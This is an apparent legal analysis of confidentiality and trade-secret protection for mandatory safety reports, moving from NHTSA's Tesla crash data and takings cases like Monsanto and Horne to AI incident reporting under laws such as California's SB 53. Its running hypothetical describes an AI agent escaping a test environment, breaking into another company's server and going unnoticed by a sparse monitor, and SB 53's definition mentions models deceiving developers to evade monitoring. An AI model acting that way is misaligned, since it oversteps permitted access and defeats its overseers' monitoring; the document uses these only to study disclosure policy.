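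NHTSA asks companies to tailor confidentiality claims narrowly and warns that asking for confidentiality does not guarantee it. The public copy omits whatever the company bracketed, even though no official has yet assessed the claim, and NHTSA keeps that information confidential until its chief counsel decides. The label on these gaps in the public data means that the missing text "may contain" confidential business information, according to NHTSA's *SGO 2021-01 Data Element Definitions*. Readers can therefore tell from the label that a company made a claim, but not whether the agency agreed with it.

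If the developer in the invented example had to use this system, it could bracket only the scoring formula in field 7 and leave the sentence about what training rewarded unbracketed. It could also bracket the whole field and wait for someone to object.

### What Tesla wrote

The three-field limit applies to the reporting form. NHTSA often follows up with questions about particular crashes, and Tesla has claimed confidentiality for much more in its answers. On 16 December 2025, Tesla filed a *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) asking the agency to protect all the marked material in a submission about 22 reported crashes. On 9 March 2026, it sent another *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) for material about eight crashes.

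The paragraph on competitive harm is identical in the two letters. Tesla asserts that release would reveal details of its software, how its vehicles operate and transmit data, and its "internal investigative processes of field incidents". Tesla does not link any of these concerns to a particular crash or document in that paragraph, or explain how a rival could use the information. The marked files might well contain valuable engineering data, but NHTSA could not tell from this description which ones do.

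Tesla's claim over its investigative processes matters most for AI incidents. In the invented report, the equivalent would be an account of how the developer traced the agent's route, which records it checked and why its staff took nine days to notice. Tesla's method of investigating crashes is not a trade secret in FOIA's narrow sense, because Tesla doesn't use it to make cars. Tesla would have to show that the method is confidential commercial information, and a requester could cite in reply the New York ruling that a company's internal analysis of misconduct was not commercial.

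Tesla explained its reasoning more fully in a *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) dated 10 December, which concerned a separate defect investigation. It wrote that the submission "may reveal" how Tesla examines incidents, collects data from vehicles and conducts customer service. Tesla said competitors could use the material to improve their software, vehicles and investigations, and that "nefarious actors" might use it to smear the company's brand.

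Some of these arguments are stronger than others. A competitor that could see how a rival's software works would save money on its own development, which is the kind of harm the court accepted in *Seife*. The fear of a smear is about bad publicity, which the D.C. Circuit has ruled does not by itself make information commercial. A rival that learned to investigate crashes better would gain commercially, but its cars would probably become safer too.

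Tesla also argued that NHTSA had given it "at least some assurances" of secrecy, because Tesla regularly asks for confidential treatment of such material and NHTSA has a long history of granting it. This argument proved important in court. Tesla also cited privacy as a reason to protect the entire submission, since it contained full vehicle identification numbers, which could identify owners. NHTSA could meet that concern by blacking out part of each number. NHTSA (2007) had already adopted a rule that protects only the last six characters in certain reports of deaths and injuries.

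Finally, Tesla asked for secrecy "in perpetuity". It gave no reason why data about a particular software release would still help a competitor years after Tesla had replaced that release.

Tesla used much of the same wording in other requests. Its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), written in December after NHTSA had asked about a single report, opens the same way. So does its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) of 21 November, which covers its answers to an audit of whether it had reported crashes late. Standard wording saves a company time and does not make a claim false, but it leaves the agency to work out which parts of a submission are sensitive.

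### What happens when someone asks for the report

A confidentiality claim may sit untested in the agency's files for years until someone requests the record under FOIA. Executive Order 12600, which President Reagan issued in 1987, then requires an agency that thinks it may have to release information marked as confidential to notify the company that submitted it. The agency must give the company a reasonable time to explain why the information should stay secret, and must tell the requester that it has done so.

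If the agency still intends to release the information after considering the company's objection, it must send the company a written explanation and a release date that leaves it time to go to court. At NHTSA, the company can first petition the chief counsel to reconsider. If the agency decides to withhold the information, it releases whatever it can separate from the confidential parts. The requester can then appeal within the agency and, after that, sue.

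Executive Order 12600 is meant to give a company a say before an agency releases information it can't take back, but the order doesn't itself make anything confidential. It gives the requester no matching right to see and answer the company's objection before the agency decides. After an AI incident, an agency could therefore hear in detail from the developer about the commercial harm of publication and hear nothing from other developers about the value of the information to them.

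### The Trade Secrets Act and the company's right to sue

Under the Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who discloses confidential business information in a way "not authorized by law" may also commit a crime, and can face a fine, up to a year in prison and removal from office. Besides trade secrets, the Act covers processes, operations, "style of work" and several kinds of financial data. The D.C. Circuit held in *CNA Financial Corp. v. Donovan* (1987) that it covers at least as much information as Exemption 4.

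If information falls outside every FOIA exemption, FOIA requires the agency to release it, so the release is authorized by law and the official commits no crime under the Trade Secrets Act. If Exemption 4 covers the information, FOIA permits the agency to withhold it but doesn't authorize its release. The Trade Secrets Act then forbids the agency to publish it voluntarily, unless another statute or a valid regulation gives permission. An agency therefore can't waive Exemption 4 just because it thinks the public would benefit.

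In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court explained how companies can enforce this limit. Chrysler was a government contractor and had to file reports about its employment of women and minorities, much like the workforce reports in the Ninth Circuit's 2025 case. It sued to stop the government from releasing records about a Chrysler assembly plant in Delaware. Chrysler first argued that FOIA's exemptions require agencies to keep information secret. The Court disagreed because FOIA is a disclosure statute, and its exemptions only permit agencies to withhold information. Chrysler also argued that it could sue directly under the Trade Secrets Act. The Court rejected this because the act is a criminal statute that gives companies no right to sue.

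The Court left Chrysler one route, a suit under the Administrative Procedure Act, which allows a judge to set aside a federal agency's action if it is "not in accordance with law". A release that violates the Trade Secrets Act meets that description. Such a lawsuit is called a reverse-FOIA suit because the company sues to stop a release instead of to obtain one. Companies bring these suits over safety information as well as employment data. In *Sunoco Pipeline v. Department of Transportation*, for example, a pipeline operator sued to stop the release of safety data.

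In *Chrysler*, the government also relied on Labor Department regulations that allowed it to disclose the records. The Court held that these regulations could not authorize the release for the purposes of the Trade Secrets Act, because Congress had not given the department the power to make binding rules on that subject and the department had not followed the procedure for making them. A notice of publication on an AI incident form therefore probably can't authorize officials to publish a scoring formula that is a trade secret in FOIA's sense. The government would need a statute or a properly made regulation to do that.

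The two kinds of lawsuit also put different burdens on the parties. When a requester sues, the judge considers the exemption afresh and the agency has to prove that it applies. When a company sues, the judge normally looks at the record the agency had before it and asks whether the decision to release was lawful and reasonable. A company that sent only general assertions of harm will have little in that record to rely on. Officials may still prefer to withhold information in doubtful cases, because they can be sued for either decision but prosecuted only for an unlawful release.

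### The Washington Post's lawsuit

NHTSA mostly accepted Tesla's claims, so the challenge came from a requester, The Washington Post, which had asked for records about the safety of vehicles with advanced driver-assistance systems. NHTSA released crash data but withheld the crash locations and the three fields that companies may claim as confidential, and the Post sued. In June 2025, Tesla asked the judge to reject the newspaper's demand, arguing that disclosure would cause it competitive harm, according to The Drive's *Elon Musk’s Tesla Cries ‘Competitive Harm’ Over Self-Driving Crash Data Disclosure* (2025).

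The court decided *WP Company v. NHTSA* on 25 March 2026 on motions for summary judgment, which let a judge decide a case without a trial if the parties do not genuinely disagree about any important fact. NHTSA and Tesla won on Tesla's software and hardware versions and its crash narratives, but not on whether its cars were within their operational design domain. NHTSA also failed to justify its redactions of data from other manufacturers. FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions* (2026), a digest of public-records rulings, gives the fullest account of the reasoning.

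**Evidence of confidentiality.** NHTSA pointed out that the manufacturers had requested confidential treatment and that it had granted their requests. The court accepted that this might indicate how the companies treated the information but held that it was not enough by itself. A request to the government doesn't prove that a company keeps the information private in its daily business. The court also looked at each company's own practice, not the industry's. This is stricter than the Justice Department's 2019 guidance, which lets an agency consider general industry practice.

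Tesla had joined the case and supplied evidence about its own practices, which filled the gaps in NHTSA's statement for at least some categories of data. The other manufacturers' data had no such support. On the same day, a court in Washington reached a similar conclusion in a case about a retracted medical article. The National Cancer Institute's witness had not explained how they knew the journal's privacy practices, and the court let the agency file more evidence. Both rulings suggest that an agency can't establish a company's practices just by asserting them, and that a company that wants to protect its report may have to describe those practices in court itself.

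The Post argued that version numbers could not be confidential because Tesla drivers can see them on their phones or on the car's touchscreen. The court rejected this argument, distinguishing the individual data points available to a driver from the combined data that Tesla had given the government. The distinction has some merit, since an owner can look up the version in one car but can't use it to sort hundreds of crashes by version. Anyone who had the full table and knew how far each version had been driven could check whether cars crashed less often on a newer release than on the one before it. That comparison would be useful to competitors and to people deciding whether to turn the software on.

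**Assurances.** The court agreed with other judges in Washington that the government's assurances are at least relevant to whether information is confidential, but left open whether they are essential. It found that NHTSA had "routinely" granted Tesla's requests, with few exceptions, and that Tesla had reasonably come to rely on this. In the order, NHTSA warns companies that it might refuse their claims, but the court gave more weight to the agency's history of accepting them.

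That finding gives early decisions a lasting effect. If an agency approves vague claims because nobody has yet asked for the records, the company can later cite those approvals as a reason to expect secrecy. An agency that starts to collect AI incident reports could avoid this by refusing unsupported claims from the start or by approving them only for a fixed period.

**Harm.** The court required foreseeable harm to the submitter's economic or business interests, much as in *Seife*, and asked whether that harm would dissuade others from giving the government similar information. Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026) reported that the court found disclosure of the versions and narratives would cause competitive harm. For the operational design domain, the court could not conclude that NHTSA had met its burden, because the parties still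 genuinely disputed whether release would cause foreseeable harm, so the ruling did not settle whether the public would get that data.

The different results make sense given what the fields contain. A narrative can describe how a system reacted to an obstacle and what the car recorded, and version numbers let a rival compare releases. The operational design domain field records only whether the car was being used in the conditions it was designed for, and a competitor would struggle to copy anything from that yes-or-no answer. The answer does let a safety researcher distinguish a system that failed at its intended task from one that drivers could use where it was never meant to work.

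The second half of the court's test, about dissuading others, fits crash reports less well because companies must file them or face daily penalties. Fear of publication could still lead companies to write shorter narratives, so the quality of the reports is a more realistic concern than their number.

**Location.** NHTSA had also withheld the coordinates, addresses and zip codes of crashes under Exemption 6, which protects personal privacy. The court thought the privacy interest was very small, because the spreadsheet alone did not identify anyone, and that the public interest was large enough to matter. But it wanted more information before weighing the two. Courts weigh the public interest under Exemption 6 but, according to *Seife*, can't do so under Exemption 4. The Post could therefore argue that the public needs to know where these crashes happen, though arguing public need could not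 help it obtain the narratives.

The court was satisfied that NHTSA had released everything it could separate from the protected material. Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, accepts that some proprietary technical details deserve protection, but it objects in particular to the withholding of the narratives, which it says help researchers and the public understand how a crash occurred.

### From car crashes to AI incidents

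The table compares the three disputed fields with the eight-field report. The comparison is loose because a car crash and an agent's escape from a test environment produce different records.

| Field in the crash report | Result for Tesla's data | Closest part of the invented AI incident report |
|---|---|---|
| System version | NHTSA may withhold it | Field 2, model name and version |
| Narrative | NHTSA may withhold it | Field 3 and the written explanations in fields 6 to 8 |
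| Within operational design domain? | NHTSA had not shown harm from release | The statement in field 3 that the agent left the test environment |

The ruling helps AI developers most in keeping a model's name confidential. The court let NHTSA withhold Tesla's software version even though customers could see their own. A developer could therefore argue that the name of a model already on sale should be withheld too, because a government list of incidents by model would help its rivals compare products. The argument is stronger for a large table than for a single report. NHTSA collects many crash reports from each large manufacturer, while a report that one named model escaped from one test contains no combined data for a rival to analyse.

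A requester could cite the ruling on operating conditions. An event often counts as an incident because an AI system acted outside the limits its developer had set. If releasing a yes-or-no answer about a car's operating conditions is not obviously harmful, then releasing the bare fact that an agent left its permitted environment shouldn't be either. The developer would still have a stronger claim over the details of how the agent got out.

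The decision also has limits as a precedent. Other judges don't have to follow a federal trial court's ruling, and a FOIA decision doesn't control how California handles a report filed under state law. The court's conclusions also depended on evidence about Tesla's practices. OpenAI would find it harder to show that it customarily keeps such information private, because it published so much about the Hugging Face incident. A developer that publishes nothing could make that argument more easily, and under this ruling OpenAI's openness would not count against that developer.

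NHTSA's reason for publishing most of its form does not transfer well to AI. Crashes on public roads leave witnesses, damaged vehicles and police reports, so the agency could plausibly treat most of the facts as available elsewhere. A reporter who can't get Tesla's narrative may be able to find a driver, witness or police officer who saw the crash. When an agent misbehaves inside a developer's own systems, the developer may hold the only records. An AI agency could still give notice that it will publish certain fields, but the public would lose more from any redaction.

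Tesla's letters also suggest a weakness in giving notice of publication only for the initial report. NHTSA's promise to publish covers that report, but the detailed evidence comes later, in answers to follow-up questions. An AI agency that published the initial report but didn't say how it would treat later submissions would probably receive the most useful explanations in those submissions, under a general claim of confidentiality. It could prevent this by stating in each follow-up request which answers it expects to publish.

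NHTSA has informed the public about one investigation without releasing the files, by publishing its own findings. Tesla's two letters about crash data are part of this investigation, which examines how the company's driving software performs in poor visibility. NHTSA described the limitations of Tesla's camera-only system and the updates Tesla made in response to known crashes. It also disclosed that on 28 June 2024 Tesla began developing an update to the software that detects degraded camera vision. That was one day after the company filed its report on a fatal crash in November 2023.

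These public findings describe a weakness in the system and what the company did about it and when, which is roughly what fields 7 and 8 would contain in general form. Because they are the agency's own conclusions, Exemption 4 does not cover them. But to produce such findings, an agency needs the legal power to make companies answer its questions and investigators who understand the technology. NHTSA has both for cars, but no federal agency yet has both for general-purpose AI.

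## Can the government publish a submitted trade secret without paying for it?

Congress could give an agency those powers over AI and also order it to publish the reports it collects. A new statute can authorize releases that agencies may refuse under FOIA and that would otherwise be crimes under the Trade Secrets Act, so a developer that wanted to keep its report private would have to rely on the Constitution. The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. Unlike land, a trade secret is property that the government can destroy just by disclosing it.

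The U.S. Supreme Court has ruled on the taking of a trade secret only once, in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). The secrets in that case were safety data, so the case is closer to AI incident reports than one about a recipe would be.

### Monsanto's safety data

To sell a pesticide in the United States, a company must register it with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and submit research on its effects. Monsanto, a chemical company, spent more than $23.6 million on the health, safety and environmental data in its applications. It used the data to develop other products, and guarded the data closely because competitors could have used it too.

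A 1978 amendment to the pesticide statute let the EPA rely on one company's data when it assessed a rival's application. The rival usually had to offer to pay, and some data were reserved for the original company's exclusive use for the first ten years. The amendment also let the EPA release health, safety and environmental data to the public, even if they were trade secrets. Monsanto sued, and a federal trial judge blocked both provisions. The judge saw little public benefit in releasing the data, because people could rely on the EPA's decision to register a product and on the label.

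The Supreme Court replied that Congress decides how much the public should see. It added that outsiders can use published data to check the EPA's decisions and work out the risks of their own use of a product. Published AI incident reports would similarly let outsiders check whether a regulator had responded properly.

The Court first had to decide whether data can be property. The Constitution protects property without defining it, so the Court looked to state law. Missouri treated trade secrets as property, and the EPA had agreed that much of Monsanto's data contained or related to trade secrets. A company can also sell a trade secret or put it in a trust, as it can with tangible property. The Court held that the Takings Clause protects a trade secret to the extent that state law recognises it as property.

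State definitions of a trade secret are broader than FOIA's, so the Takings Clause could protect even the alert thresholds in field 8 of the invented report. The holding does not cover the date the agent escaped, or confidential business information that is not a trade secret, such as the name of an unannounced model.

### Why the filing date decided the case

Government action can reduce the value of property without amounting to a taking. Courts usually weigh three factors from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978): the economic impact of the action, its interference with the owner's "reasonable investment-backed expectations", and its character. A reasonable expectation must be more than the owner's own hope. In Monsanto's case, the Court found the expectations factor so strong that it settled the question for much of the data without the other two. Monsanto's reasonable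 expectations depended on the law in force when it submitted the data.

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the pesticide statute then provided | Is publication under the 1978 amendment a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | It kept formulas secret but did not mention health and safety data | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | Companies could mark trade secrets, and the EPA could not publish them | Yes, if Monsanto marked the data, they were trade secrets under Missouri law and it received no adequate compensation |
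| After 30 September 1978 | The EPA could publish most health and safety data, including trade secrets | No |

The Court found no taking in the last period, because Monsanto knew the terms, submitted the data anyway and received a registration in return. The Court wrote that such an exchange "can hardly be called a taking" as long as the company knows the conditions and those conditions are rationally related to a legitimate government interest.

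In the middle period, the statute had given Monsanto an explicit guarantee, so publishing the data later would defeat an expectation the government had created. The Court also rejected the EPA's argument that the newer federal law overrode Missouri's property law, because on that reasoning Congress could abolish any property right without paying for it.

The justices disagreed about data submitted in the earliest period, before 1972. The pesticide statute had promised nothing about safety data, and the majority held that the Trade Secrets Act was no substitute for an express promise. Because pesticides had long attracted public concern and regulation, the majority thought Monsanto should have seen a substantial possibility that the government would one day decide to publish. Justice O'Connor dissented on this point. She noted that the government's policy before 1972 was to keep the data confidential,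 and that the Trade Secrets Act made it a crime to publish them. She saw no reason why a ban in the pesticide statute should create a reasonable expectation of confidentiality when a general ban backed by criminal penalties did not. The majority answered her argument only briefly, and her argument remains the best one for a company that filed under a law that did not address publication.

The Court judged Monsanto's expectations as of the day it submitted its data. In 1975, Congress tried to extend the 1972 protections to data filed since January 1970, but this did not help Monsanto, which could not have relied in 1970 on a promise Congress had not yet made. By the same logic, an agency cannot cancel an earlier promise by issuing a notice of publication after it receives a report.

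### The remedy is money

Even for the middle period, Monsanto could not stop the EPA from publishing. The Takings Clause requires the government to pay for property it takes, but not in advance. A company can claim compensation afterwards under the Tucker Act, a federal statute that lets people bring constitutional claims for money against the United States. The Court therefore held that the trial judge should not have blocked the 1978 provisions, and stressed that its opinion did not prevent the EPA from disclosing the data as the pesticide statute allowed.

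This makes it expensive for the government to break a promise of confidentiality, but it does not prevent publication. If Congress authorizes publication of a detail that other developers urgently need, the agency can publish it and dispute the amount of compensation later.

The government might owe a developer less than the developer expects. The value of a trade secret lies in the advantage it gives over competitors, and a footnote in *Monsanto* excludes other losses. If published data reveal that a product has harmful side effects and customers stop buying it, the company has lost sales because customers value the product less, not because a rival has copied anything, and that loss "cannot constitute the taking of a trade secret". An AI developer whose customers leave after reading how its agent broke into another company's server would have no claim for the lost business, even if it could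 claim for a formula in the same report.

*Monsanto* suggests that a reporting law should state, before companies file, which facts the government will publish, and should promise secrecy only for facts the government is willing to keep secret or pay for. A company has a claim only if the promise was explicit. The Department of Agriculture, which ran the pesticide program until 1970, had kept safety data private in practice, but this did not help Monsanto. Past practice did help Tesla under FOIA, where a judge accepted that the company could expect confidentiality because NHTSA had habitually granted its requests for it.

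### Tobacco, raisins and the choice to leave the market

The rule about notice depends on describing the company's submission as a voluntary exchange. Later courts have questioned that description when all the company gets in return is permission to carry on its ordinary business.

The clearest example is *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), decided by the First Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Massachusetts. A 1996 state law required tobacco companies to report every additive in each brand, ranked by quantity. The state could publish the information if there was a reasonable scientific basis for thinking that this "could reduce risks to public health" and its attorney general advised that publication would not be an unconstitutional taking. The companies had tried and failed to copy each other's products by chemical analysis. They argued that a ranked list of ingredients would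 make copying much easier, and the state did not dispute this.

Two of the three judges struck the law down, for different reasons. Judge Torruella weighed the three *Penn Central* factors and found that the companies had some reason to expect secrecy, that the possible loss was enormous, and that the state could destroy a valuable secret merely by finding that publication "could" help. He pointed to less strict laws that the companies had obeyed without complaint. Texas collected ranked lists but kept trade secrets confidential, while Minnesota required companies to report only certain harmful substances and published that information. He also suspected that a complete list might be worse for public health, because people could overlook the dangerous ingredient among the harmless ones.

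Judge Selya thought this weighing unnecessary. He read *Monsanto* to mean that once a company reasonably expects its secret to stay secret, the government must pay to publish it, however good the government's reasons. Judge Lipez dissented because the state might publish only a few harmful ingredients, which he thought would be constitutional. State regulations also gave companies 60 days' notice of any publication and let them delay it by going to court.

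Both judges in the majority, Torruella and Selya, distinguished *Monsanto* because Monsanto had already submitted its data, while the tobacco companies sued before submitting theirs. They agreed that a company that submits data without a guarantee of confidentiality can't later object to its publication. An AI developer that wanted to rely on their ruling would therefore have to sue before submitting its report.

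Torruella also denied that Massachusetts was offering anything in exchange. Monsanto had received a registration and a period of exclusive use of its data. The tobacco companies would get only permission to sell a legal product, which he compared to permission to build on one's own land.

The U.S. Supreme Court took a similar view of ordinary commerce in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). To keep the raisin market orderly, a federal program required growers to set aside part of their crop for the government free of charge, 47 per cent one year and 30 per cent the next. The Horne family refused, and the government fined them about $480,000 for the missing raisins and about $200,000 more for disobedience. The government argued that growers chose to enter the raisin market and could sell their grapes for wine instead. The Court rejected this argument. It held that the government had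 taken the raisins, and that permission to sell the rest was not a benefit the government could offer in exchange for the growers' right to compensation.

*Horne* narrowed *Monsanto* without overruling it. The Pacific Legal Foundation's *The right to use your property isn't a privilege* quotes the Court's refusal to treat basic and familiar uses of property as a government benefit comparable to a permit to sell hazardous chemicals. *Takings Clause*, a summary of the case, reports that the Court added that raisins "are not dangerous pesticides; they are a healthy snack".

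An AI developer would argue that it is in the Hornes' position, because the law orders it to file an incident report and gives it no licence in return. The government has two decent replies. The first is that in *Horne* it took ownership of actual raisins, which the Court distinguished from regulation, whereas a developer can go on using a scoring formula after the government publishes it. *Monsanto* weakens this reply, because the Court there treated exclusive access as the whole point of a trade secret. The better reply is that the Court in *Horne* contrasted raisins with dangerous products, and an AI model that breaks into other companies' servers is more like a pesticide than like raisins. But the model's danger doesn't give the developer anything in exchange for its report. A statute that required a licence to train or run such models, and made incident reporting a condition of that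 licence, would follow *Monsanto* more closely.

Whether the developer can realistically leave the market matters for the same reason. In *Monsanto*, the Court noted that a company could give up its American registration and sell a pesticide only abroad if it valued the secret more than sales in the United States. Selya thought tobacco companies had no real choice between publishing and abandoning Massachusetts. An AI developer may have even less choice. In the invented report, the agent escaped during testing, before the model was on sale, so the developer could not have avoided the duty to report by withdrawing a product. It would have had to stop testing such models in places where the law applied.

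If a court accepted this argument, it would no longer treat the filing as a voluntary exchange, but under Torruella's approach it would still weigh the public interest against the developer's loss, so the developer could still lose. The case for publication is stronger for an incident report than for a list of ingredients, because something has already gone wrong. A law that let officials publish a secret only after finding that publication would help prevent a recurrence would avoid much of Torruella's objection to the word "could". Selya's approach does not allow a court to weigh these interests, and the Supreme Court has not chosen between the two approaches.

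### xAI v. Bonta

The first major test of these arguments for AI concerns training data rather than incidents. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI systems offered to Californians to post a summary of their training data on their websites. The summary must be "high-level" and address twelve listed topics, according to Chambers' legal guide *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). The topics include where the data came from and whether it contains personal information or copyrighted work. Hattingh notes that the law has no exception for trade secrets and covers models released as far back as January 2022.

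xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. In xAI's *Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), it asked the court to suspend the law while the case continued. It argued that developers compete by finding good data that their rivals do not use, so a description of its datasets would show those rivals how to copy its models or improve their own. Consumers, it said, care how a model performs and would gain little from the technical details. On this account, the law effects a "per se" taking, meaning one for which the government must pay without any weighing of factors. Failing that, xAI argued that it was a taking under the *Penn Central* factors. The company also claimed that the law compels speech in breach of the First Amendment and is too vague.

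Judge Jesus Bernal denied the injunction on 4 March 2026. He found that xAI had not shown that the law would affect any trade secrets, according to Weld's *XAI Fails To Block California's Disclosure Law* (2026). In his order, he criticised the company's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). He decided only that xAI had not met the demanding standard for emergency relief, not that the law was constitutional, according to the law firm Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator*.

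xAI's problem resembles the one in Tesla's letters to NHTSA. It is plausible that xAI has valuable methods for choosing data, but the company had to connect a particular secret to a particular item that the law made it publish. OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their summaries, which made it harder to argue that any summary would give the secrets away. A developer that objected to publication of field 7 could be more specific, since it could point to the scoring formula. If it objected to a sentence saying that training had rewarded the agent for getting around obstacles, it would probably meet the same response as xAI.

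xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. Its opening brief in May called the ruling "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. California answered on 15 July that the law requires factual information to help consumers choose between models, which it called "classic commercial speech" in a passage quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). A week later, the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University filed a brief supporting the law against the free-speech claim. Its case page, the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), then listed briefing as ongoing. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a guide by an advocacy group that supports the law, expected a decision before the end of the year. AB 2013 remained in force during the briefing.

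### How serious is the risk for AI disclosure laws?

Two commentaries on the case agree that high-level summaries are unlikely to take anyone's trade secrets, but they differ on how much lawmakers should worry about more detailed disclosures.

Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Lawfare), argues that as AI disclosure laws become more detailed, some will reach real trade secrets. AI companies depend on trade secrets more than most companies do, because copyright and patents protect model weights and training know-how poorly. Legislators also often turn to transparency requirements when they can't agree on what AI systems should be allowed to do. Musser advises lawmakers to use performance standards instead of disclosure requirements where they would work as well, to avoid promising secrecy for information they may later want to publish, and to give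 companies a way to claim compensation outside court.

He considers compensation perhaps the most important of these, and says the First Circuit struck down the tobacco law because it had no mechanism for providing it. Torruella's reasoning was more complicated. He acknowledged that courts normally don't block a taking when the owner can sue for compensation afterwards, but he let the injunction stand because Massachusetts had not raised the point on appeal. If it had, the state might have kept its law and faced claims for money instead. Including a compensation mechanism is still sensible, particularly for states, since the Tucker Act covers only claims against the United States.

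Musser sees mostly a hazard, but Hattingh, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, sees an opportunity for lawmakers. He doubts that xAI can prove a per se taking, and knows of no one who has done so for a trade secret. He also argues that xAI could not reasonably have assumed it would escape regulation, because AI is a new industry with no long tradition of protecting summaries of training data. A company's position grows stronger once it has built its business around settled rules, so he thinks lawmakers should decide now what developers may expect to keep secret.

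Hattingh is more persuasive about laws that apply to future incidents. A developer that knows today that a government will publish the causes of AI incidents can take this into account before it trains its next model. His argument is weaker for secrets that already exist. He partly concedes this when he says that applying California's law to models released since 2022 weakens the state's case. The developers of those models can no longer opt out. An incident reporting law could raise the same problem on a smaller scale, because an incident next year may expose a training method that the developer perfected three years ago.

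Hattingh and Musser are both fairly optimistic that the government can publish safety information without paying for it. Hattingh thinks laws about catastrophic risk are easier to defend because the public interest is more obvious. Musser notes that the government sometimes owes nothing for property it takes in an emergency, and that states have traditionally had more freedom when they protect public health. He thinks courts might extend these principles to the safety testing of advanced models, though none has yet.

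### Publishing a secret and reporting it to an agency

AB 2013 requires developers to publish the information themselves, and anything secret in it stops being secret once it is posted. A developer therefore has to object before complying, as xAI did, and must describe the harm before it happens. It can also raise a free-speech claim, because the law makes it address the public.

A duty to report to an agency does less immediate damage, because the developer loses little if the agency must keep the report confidential and the information stays secret. The tobacco companies never challenged the Texas law that worked this way. A taking becomes possible only when the agency publishes the secret or lets a competitor use it.

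An agency that can publish later falls in between, and Torruella and Lipez disagreed about this case. Torruella thought that the companies would lose their secrets by filing, since the state promised confidentiality only until it decided otherwise. Lipez thought that they would keep their claims, because the regulations protected the lists until a court had ruled on any challenge. A reporting law can adopt Lipez's view by stating that the agency will keep marked secrets confidential, warn the developer before publishing any of them, and wait for a court ruling if the developer objects. This makes the duty to report easier to defend but slows publication, which could matter if other developers are running systems with the same weakness.

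The government may also have to pay if it shares a trade secret privately. In *Monsanto*, the EPA's use of the data to approve a rival's product could be a taking even if the public never saw the data. A regulator that promised secrecy and then privately gave one developer's scoring formula to competitors would face a similar risk.

### The invented report under a promise, silence and notice

Suppose the developer files its report with a federal agency in 2027. Two years later, Congress orders the agency to publish every report it holds, in full.

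**If the 2027 law promised secrecy** for marked trade secrets, and the developer marked its formulas, adapted task texts and alert thresholds, publishing them would probably be a taking. The agency could still publish, but the developer could sue for just compensation, which *Horne* describes as normally the market value at the time of the taking. The old scoring formula taught an agent to go around blocked connections, so few rivals would pay much for it, except perhaps to avoid the same mistake. The new formula and the program that kept the agent working for 30 hours could be worth much more. The developer would get nothing for the dates, the harm or the embarrassment of having monitored only one session in fifty, and would have a weak claim for any secret it forgot to mark. If the promise appeared only on an agency's form and not in the statute, the result is harder to predict, because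 *Monsanto* involved a guarantee from Congress but the Court also spoke more generally of an "express promise".

**If the 2027 law did not address publication**, the agency would probably have withheld the private technical details until Congress acted, because FOIA usually favors the company when the law is silent. Under *Monsanto*, however, that silence favors the government, which could now publish the details without paying. The developer's best response would be that it had less warning than Monsanto, because pesticides had a long history of regulation and advanced AI had almost none in 2027. It could add O'Connor's point about the Trade Secrets Act. But Hattingh's argument about new industries applies with more force to a company that was already filing mandatory incident reports, since it could hardly claim surprise that the government was interested in them. The government would probably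 win, though a court could distinguish the two industries.

If the 2027 law gave notice that the agency would publish all eight fields, a developer that filed without objecting would have almost no claim, even for the formulas. It could do better by suing before it filed, citing *Philip Morris* and *Horne* and arguing that it would lose the formula as a trade secret and had received nothing in exchange. The government could avoid most of that dispute with a narrower notice that excluded the formulas and other technical details from publication. Like Minnesota's tobacco law, this would inform people of the danger without revealing those details to competitors, and the developer would struggle to name any property that the government had taken.

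## What do US AI reporting rules let developers keep from the public?

California's law on the most advanced AI models, SB 53, requires developers to report serious incidents to the state and exempts those reports entirely from the state's public-records law. A developer that files there therefore doesn't need to claim that anything in its report is a trade secret, though it may have to in New York, in Illinois and at the federal level.

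### What California collects and exempts

SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025, according to the bill record in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). It applies to "frontier developers", companies that train models with more than a set amount of computing power. They must report "critical safety incidents" to the Office of Emergency Services, the agency that coordinates the state's response to disasters. The term covers four kinds of event:

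- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft, that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's deception of its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The act's reporting section, published by Counsel Stack, gives developers 15 days after discovering an incident to report it. The state's form must ask for the incident's date, why it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of the model. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to.

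None of these questions requires a scoring formula or a set of alert thresholds. The form covers roughly the first date in field 1 of the invented report and a short version of fields 3 and 4. It doesn't have to cover when the developer noticed the incident, what the monitor failed to detect or what the developer changed afterwards. A developer could probably complete the form without revealing a trade secret.

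The act nevertheless exempts the entire report from the California Public Records Act, whether or not it contains trade secrets or commercially valuable information. Even the date of the incident is exempt, though a federal agency would probably have to release it under FOIA.

Earlier drafts of SB 53, which sent incident reports to the state's attorney general, also exempted them from public disclosure. California's constitution requires lawmakers who limit access to public records to make findings about the interest they are protecting and why it needs protection, and the act includes such findings. The Legislature exempted all critical safety incident reports at once, whereas under FOIA agencies and courts decide whether each record is exempt.

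The exemption also covers developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, and reports from employees under the act's whistleblower protections. Members of the public can also report incidents to the state, and their reports are probably exempt too, because the exemption depends on a report's subject and where it was sent, not on who wrote it.

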